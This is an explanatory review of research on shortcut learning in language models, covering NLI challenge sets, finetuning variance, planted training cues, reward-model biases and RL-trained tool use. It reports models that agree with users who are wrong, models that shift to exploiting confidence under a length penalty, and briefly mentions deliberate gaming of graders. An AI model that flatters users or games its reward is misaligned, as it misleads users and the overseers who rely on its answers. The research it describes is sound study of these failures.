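The best-known evidence in favour of prompting comes from *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022). The paper compared GPT-3, prompted with 16 examples from MNLI or QQP, with finetuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, finetuned | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, finetuned | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |
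| GPT-3, prompted | 77.6% | 75.3% | 83.5% | 73.7% |

Si and colleagues emphasize the small gap between GPT-3's accuracy on an ordinary test set, MNLI, and on a challenge set, HANS. The gap was only 2.3 points, largely because GPT-3 did worse than RoBERTa on MNLI. GPT-3 also scored slightly below RoBERTa on HANS. Its lead of more than 30 points over RoBERTa on PAWS is much better evidence of robustness.

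GPT-3's average on HANS also hides large differences between the three heuristics:

| Heuristic | Accuracy where it is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| Subsequence | 84.0% | 53.7% |
| Constituent | 87.2% | 42.2% |

GPT-3 showed no sign of the general overlap shortcut, but it often accepted a hypothesis that was an unbroken part of the premise. Si and colleagues suspect that this bias came from pretraining. If so, a model can have one of these shortcuts but not another before finetuning.

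Prompting a large model was not enough by itself to do well on PAWS, where another GPT-3 version with 175 billion parameters scored only 42.4%. When Si and colleagues gave the better version 16 examples instead of four, its QQP score rose from 78.2% to 83.5%, but its PAWS score fell from 80.5% to 73.7%. The change was in the same direction as in Utama and colleagues' finetuning experiment, but much smaller.

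GPT-3 was also about 500 times the size of RoBERTa-large, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with that of size. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) separated the two effects by finetuning and prompting the same OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Both methods used 16 examples from either MNLI, without its neutral pairs, or RTE, a smaller NLI dataset. The table shows the finetuned model's average accuracy minus the prompted model's on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

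| Finetuned model | Prompted model | Trained on RTE | Trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30 billion | −11 points | −7 points |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 points | +9 points |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 points | +8 points |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 points | 0 points |

At equal size, finetuned models did as well as prompted ones or better. Prompting looks better when a large prompted model is compared with a small finetuned one. This is a strong objection to reading the GPT-3 results as evidence against finetuning. The equal-size comparison doesn't show that finetuning is generally more robust, though, because most of the prompted OPT models scored close to chance on HANS, and a model that hasn't learned the task from its prompt can't show much resistance to a shortcut.

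The objection about model size doesn't apply to Utama and colleagues, who tested the same network before and after finetuning. But Utama and colleagues found that more labelled data made RoBERTa-large worse on HANS, while Mosbach and colleagues found that it made large OPT models better. The smallest OPT models improved on the training task but stayed poor on HANS, so Mosbach and colleagues attribute the disagreement to RoBERTa-large's small size (about 350 million parameters). This is plausible, but the studies also used different kinds of model and different versions of MNLI.

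Results also depend on when training stops. Many of the best OPT results come from choosing the point in each run with the highest HANS score. When Mosbach and colleagues finetuned on 16 examples and chose the point by ordinary accuracy instead, only the largest models did well on HANS. A developer would need some counterexamples to choose the better stopping point, but perhaps not many. For a 13-billion-parameter model, scores on 50 HANS examples correlated at 0.99 with scores on the full set.

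### Why one finetuning run is weak evidence

Finetuning the same pretrained weights on the same examples can produce models that follow different rules. McCoy and colleagues finetuned BERT a hundred times, and every run scored about 84% on MNLI. The table shows how the runs did on the HANS counterexamples.

| Heuristic | Lowest run | Average | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
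| Lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 points |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 points |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 points |

On ordinary MNLI pairs, two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. All hundred runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs, and all were wrong on 526. The runs agreed closely on the kind of data they had trained on, and differed most on lexical overlap pairs of a kind too rare in MNLI to determine how a model labels them.

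This variation sets a minimum for how many runs a comparison needs. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 12 points and a researcher runs each n times, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

12 × √(2/n)

With one run of each method, the standard error of the difference is 17 points, so a 15-point difference could easily be chance. With five runs of each, it falls to 7.6 points. A 10-point difference would reach two standard errors only with about 12 runs of each method. Published comparisons based on one run can't establish a small effect, though they can still be right about a large one.

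McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions with similarly low loss, and that small random differences determine which one BERT reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. Runs that did well on the overlap counterexamples lay in separate low-loss regions from those that failed. So the pretrained model and the labelled data did not fully determine which rule BERT learned.

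Larger models can be even less stable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports finetuning BERT-base and BERT-large a thousand times each on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Much of BERT-base's variation came from the small size of the test set, and correcting for this reduced the estimates to 0.21 and 2.08 points. A single BERT-large run can therefore be misleading even on ordinary test data.

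### Prompted models in the Shortcut Suite

Language models still use shortcuts without task-specific finetuning. Yuan and colleagues' Shortcut Suite covers HANS's three heuristics, negation, distracting text in different positions, and writing style. The table gives results for the constituent heuristic, first with only an instruction and then with three MNLI examples in the prompt.

| Model | Entailed, no examples | Not entailed, no examples | Entailed, three examples | Not entailed, three examples |
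|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.5% | 40.2% | 96.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 77.9% | 47.2% | 95.8% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.8% | 75.9% | 72.1% | 48.0% |

Three examples made every model except GPT-4 much more likely to answer "entailment". For GPT-3.5, accuracy on the counterexamples fell by 31 points, but its average over both kinds of pair fell only from 53.9% to 53.0%. The examples mostly moved its threshold. They could not have destroyed any knowledge, because prompting doesn't change a model's weights. Something similar may explain part of the fall in RoBERTa's accuracy after finetuning. (Cues planted deliberately in a prompt can have much larger effects, as the section on model size describes.)

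GPT-4 did well on most of the HANS pairs but not on the negation test, which adds an obvious truth such as "and green is not red" to an MNLI hypothesis. Its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often, which suggests that it relied on the word "not". GPT-4 could also have lost some accuracy by judging the new hypothesis neutral, as a reader might when the premise mentions no colours. With three worked examples and written reasoning, GPT-4 scored 67.3%.

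When the prompt contained no examples, reasoning in writing raised GPT-4's accuracy on the constituent counterexamples from 80.0% to 94.0% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 40.2% to 35.3%.

These results can't show that the shortcuts came from pretraining, because chat models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have also had instruction tuning. These models are also old, and the newer ones that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested didn't need the usual NLI cues, though they could still use those cues when words were missing.

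### Training on answers that are usually C

Planting a new cue in the labelled data gives clearer evidence that finetuning can create a shortcut. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They arranged the options so that C was correct about 75% of the time in training, but all letters were correct equally often in the test.

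When the finetuned model made a mistake, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% after training on the original data. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, the share would be 25%. Overall accuracy fell only slightly.

Bayes' rule suggests how a strong preference could do so little damage. In the skewed data, C is nine times as likely to be correct as any other particular letter, so a model that learned this would multiply C's odds by nine. If the content of a question gives A a probability of 95% and divides the rest equally among the other letters, A is still the most likely answer after the adjustment. If the content gives A only 50%, C becomes more likely than A. The cue therefore mostly changes answers the model is unsure about.

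Zhang and colleagues also ran tests on HotpotQA, where questions require several facts. They added a passage related to the correct answer to every training question, without stating the answer. The resulting model was right almost 100% of the time when the test question had such a passage, 13% of the time without one, and almost never when the passage concerned a wrong answer. Models trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% on questions without an added passage. Learning the cue therefore made the model much worse at answering without it, as one would expect if finetuning weakens or displaces robust knowledge.

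The researchers blame COCONUT, their training method, in which a model reasons through internal vectors instead of written words. But they did not finetune a model in the ordinary way on the same skewed data, so their experiments show that the skew produced a shortcut but do not show that reasoning through internal vectors made it worse. On HotpotQA, the share of errors that followed the misleading passage rose from 20% after the first epoch to nearly 100% from the second, when the model began using internal vectors. The extra training could also explain that rise.

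### Whether later training removes a cue

Developers often train a finetuned model again, which could weaken or entrench a shortcut. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied this in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first finetuned the models on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance were correlated with a score of three or four, and reversed this correlation in the test. They then used consistency training, which rewards a model for giving answers that agree with one another, usually by training it on its own answers.

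Reliance on the ambiance cue fell in 50% of 173 runs, as expected by chance. For methods that trained on the model's own answers, the average change was less than 4 points. Consistency training therefore did not reliably reduce or increase reliance on the cue. This is unsurprising, because answers from a model that relies on a cue contain no independent evidence against it.

Finetuning did strengthen a different shortcut, agreeing with the user. Africa and Mani finetuned models on maths problems in which the user always proposed a correct answer, so agreeing fitted all the examples as well as checking the answer did. The models then often agreed with wrong answers, and later consistency training reduced this behaviour in only 25% of 174 runs.

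Training on one unselected answer per question lowered the rate of wrong agreement by only 0.7 points on average. Training on answers the model had first revised itself raised it by 7.8 points. The effect therefore seems to depend on how developers choose or rewrite the answers, not just on the model having produced them. The starting model also matters, since consistency training raised the rate by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned versions.

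Later training on human-labelled data can also leave a cue in place if the cue still predicts the label. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines an image model that used text printed in the corners of chest X-rays. After further finetuning of the whole network, the model still relied on that text for 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before. The text still predicted disease in the new training data, so training did not penalise the model for using it. Models can change quickly when the new data contradict the cue, as they did when Tu and colleagues finetuned them directly on HANS.

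## Finetuning with preference data and rewards

A labelled example gives the model a right answer to copy. Many requests, such as one for advice on exercise, have no single right answer, so developers often finetune on people's preferences instead. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they chose. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

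The reward model assigns a score R(x, y) to answer y for prompt x, and it usually learns these scores from the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B))

where σ is the function from the model with two features. The language model π then maximizes

average R(x, y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this stage, the KL term measures how far π has moved from it, and β sets the penalty for moving.

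### Where a cue can enter

If people chose the longer answer more often in the reward model's training data, length predicts their choice, much as word overlap predicts entailment in MNLI. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) planted a similar cue by making the phrase "Yes, you are right" go with correct answers. A simple reward model built on BERT then scored 47% in the worst test condition, about the same as random scores (49%).

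A language model can also pick up a cue through its own trial and error. The model writes several answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, including any features that had nothing to do with the score. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why such habits might spread, though it doesn't test shortcuts. A model's internal vectors for different texts tend to point in similar directions, so part of each update makes a rewarded word more likely in other contexts too.

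Training can turn a faint preference into a strong habit. For a fixed reward, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp(R(x, y)/β)

Suppose a cue adds 0.2 to an answer's score. The reward model then predicts that people will prefer the answer with the cue 55% of the time, other things being equal. With β = 0.04, the best policy multiplies the odds of that answer by e⁵, or about 150. Real training usually stops well before this point.

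A model can learn such a cue without working out how its answers are graded. "Taking a shortcut" can also mean deliberately gaming a grader, which is a separate problem.

### Length in early reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD has answers that a language model wrote under good or bad instructions. They grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band, where answers were nearly the same length.

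| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain from length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

The data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores depended heavily on length. The 98% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell in the same length bands. With a larger β, which kept the answers shorter, the figure was 85%. Longer answers can also be more informative, so not all of this gain is spurious.

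Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% after ordinary RLHF. Any preference the judges had for length can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced even longer text, but the judges preferred it only 48% and 52% of the time.

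The best evidence about the cause comes from balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation between reward and length fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the model had apparently learned little besides length. On Stack, RLHF with the reward model trained on balanced data produced answers of 148 tokens, which the judges preferred to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. The skewed preferences therefore caused much of the length bias in two of the three datasets.

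### Changing one cue at a time

Later studies edit answers to isolate a cue. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to exaggerate one feature of an answer, such as its length or use of jargon. They then had the model rewrite the exaggerated version to remove the exaggeration, and compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. They tested four reward models and three chat models acting as judges. For each feature, they also collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs.

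The reward models preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time and longer answers 60.1% of the time. People liked lists about as much, so the models' preference for lists isn't evidence of a fault. The models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness, on more than half of the pairs.

All four reward models were trained on the same public preference dataset. In a sample of that dataset, when only one of two answers contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. As with length, a small skew in the data accompanied a large bias in the reward models.

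Bharadwaj and colleagues then finetuned the reward models on extra pairs in which only the rejected answer had the cue. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, so counterexamples work for reward models too. But these examples always count against the cue, so they can also teach the opposite bias. For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

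Some newer reward models have a reversed length bias and favour short answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. They used a wrong answer and two versions of a correct one, which averaged 171 and 477 words. An older model based on DeBERTa was more likely to choose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias from the data, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was long, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer.

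The reward models also penalized hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the one without the hedge higher, although hedging is more appropriate when an answer is wrong.

For agreement, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to questions that the reward model had previously got right.

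| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

DeBERTa agreed with wrong users most often, but it agreed with right users no more often than with wrong ones, so part of its error is probably because it is unreliable in general. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case of following the user, since it was almost perfect when the user was right and usually wrong when the user was wrong.

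Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal vectors. The same method didn't work for the bias toward agreement, because it also made the models agree less with users who were right. Agreement is hard to separate from quality, since a good answer often agrees with the user.

Written principles don't necessarily stop a reward model from favoring agreement either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to choices that a language model had made under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages flattery. The fitted model still gave agreement a positive weight. Its reward is a sum of named criteria, so developers can force that weight to be zero or negative, but most reward models aren't built this way.

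### When a penalty moves the problem

Developers can also subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this while training Llama-3.2-3B, using

reward = R(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100

The experiment used four random seeds for each of three values of λ. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty caused both.

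Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training had shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. This is plausible, because the reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that Fein and colleagues found to penalize hedging. But leaving out a hedge also shortens a response, so the length penalty alone could have raised confidence. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that doesn't penalize hedging would test these two explanations.

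### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

A program can check the answers to maths problems and puzzles, so training on them does not need a reward model and avoids its biases. Some researchers also argue that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised finetuning, where the model imitates example answers.

The best-known evidence is from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a navigation task, then tested it with a changed rule in the prompt. In the card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, compass directions became "left" and "right". The table shows accuracy under the new rules.

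| Task | Starting model | Supervised finetuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trace the failure of supervised finetuning to a shortcut. They used a similar card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Every Sokoban training prompt called the moves up, down, left and right, so a model could ignore that part of the prompt without making a mistake. After supervised finetuning on answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none where the prompt renamed the moves. When the prompt renamed the moves but the grader still accepted only the old names, the model solved 93%, so it could still play the game but was ignoring the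 instruction to use the new names.

Lin and colleagues then varied the names during training. They also tried examples with written reasoning, and reinforcement learning with the original names.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Original names | Numbers | Letters | Mixed symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers only, varied names | 91% | 89% | 92% | 84% |
| Written reasoning | 100% | 80% | 73% | 22% |
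| Written reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 76% | 55% |

Varying the names removed the shortcut without any change in the training method. With fixed names, supervised finetuning on written reasoning matched reinforcement learning closely when tested on numbers and letters, but did worse on mixed symbols. Much of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage may therefore come from the model reasoning before it answers. The reinforcement learning run also began with brief supervised finetuning on written reasoning. However, the reasoning examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the supervised results also depended on reinforcement learning.

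Unequal amounts of data can also make the comparison unfair. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning used eight sampled answers per maths question, while supervised finetuning used one. When they gave both methods the same number, about 138,000 answers in total, supervised finetuning did as well on general reasoning tests. It did better with a mixture in which 90% of the answers came from the model trained with reinforcement learning. So supervised finetuning can teach a model from answers that reinforcement learning produced, but this doesn't show that it could have done as well without reinforcement learning. The tests also weren't designed to detect shortcuts.

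Shuieh and colleagues used training data with planted cues to compare supervised finetuning with DPO and KTO, two methods that learn directly from preference pairs or ratings, without a separate reward model. On an instruction-following task where 90% of the training examples were spurious, they report average accuracy of 32.9% for supervised finetuning, 37.1% for DPO and 39.9% for KTO. They ran each model only once per condition, so these differences could be chance.

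### When a checkable reward leaves a shortcut open

A reward discourages a shortcut only if the shortcut lowers the score of something the model tries in training. GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward)/(standard deviation of rewards)

If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, and four of eight answers are right, the right ones get a weight of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all eight are right, they all get a weight of 0, even if some include a pointless web search. A shortcut can therefore survive if it changes only the steps leading to an answer. It can also survive if the cue and the proper reason for acting always occur together in training.

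Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, created both conditions. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and let the model use web search and a Python interpreter. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each run, they added one cue to every factual question and to no maths problem. The cue was a label resembling a web index, a "[REFERENCE]" tag, or an instruction to put the answer between tags. The model could learn to search either when a question required it or when the cue was present.

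They then broke the link by adding the cue to maths problems. The table shows how often the agent searched. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that the agent hadn't trained on.

| Cue | DeepMath without cue | DeepMath with cue | GSM8K without cue | GSM8K with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
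| Answer instruction | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

In agents trained without the cue, adding it raised the search rate by less than 2 points, so training had created the link between the cue and searching. On GSM8K, the web index label lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so the problem would have been hard to detect by testing final answers.

Counterexamples weakened the shortcut. On DeepMath, the answer instruction raised the search rate by 21.7 points when it appeared only on factual questions, and by 11.7 points when 20% of the questions with it were maths problems. At 30%, the effect disappeared. Yang and colleagues suggest a threshold, but they trained each agent only once, so its location is uncertain.

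Cues related to code, such as a "[CODE]" tag on the maths problems, didn't make the agent use Python noticeably more on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent never got better at the maths. Its maths accuracy stayed between 45% and 50%, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. They conclude that an agent links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well.

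Swapping the cues partly supported their explanation. As it predicts, search cues on maths problems didn't increase Python use. But code cues on factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, raised its search rate by at most 3.5 points. The cue's meaning therefore matters too, perhaps because pretraining had already connected words like "reference" with searching. To test the role of skill directly, they would need to train the agent on maths until it improved, then check whether the code cues took effect.

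Yang and colleagues also added a penalty for unnecessary tool use:

total reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was needed. A correct answer with two unnecessary searches now earned nothing. With this reward, the search rate on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less for each of the three cues, and accuracy didn't fall.

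The penalty may have worked without teaching the agent to ignore the cue. No maths problem had a cue during training, so the agent was never penalized for searching in response to one. It could have learned that maths never requires a search, or learned to search less in general. The results with the penalty cover only maths, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.
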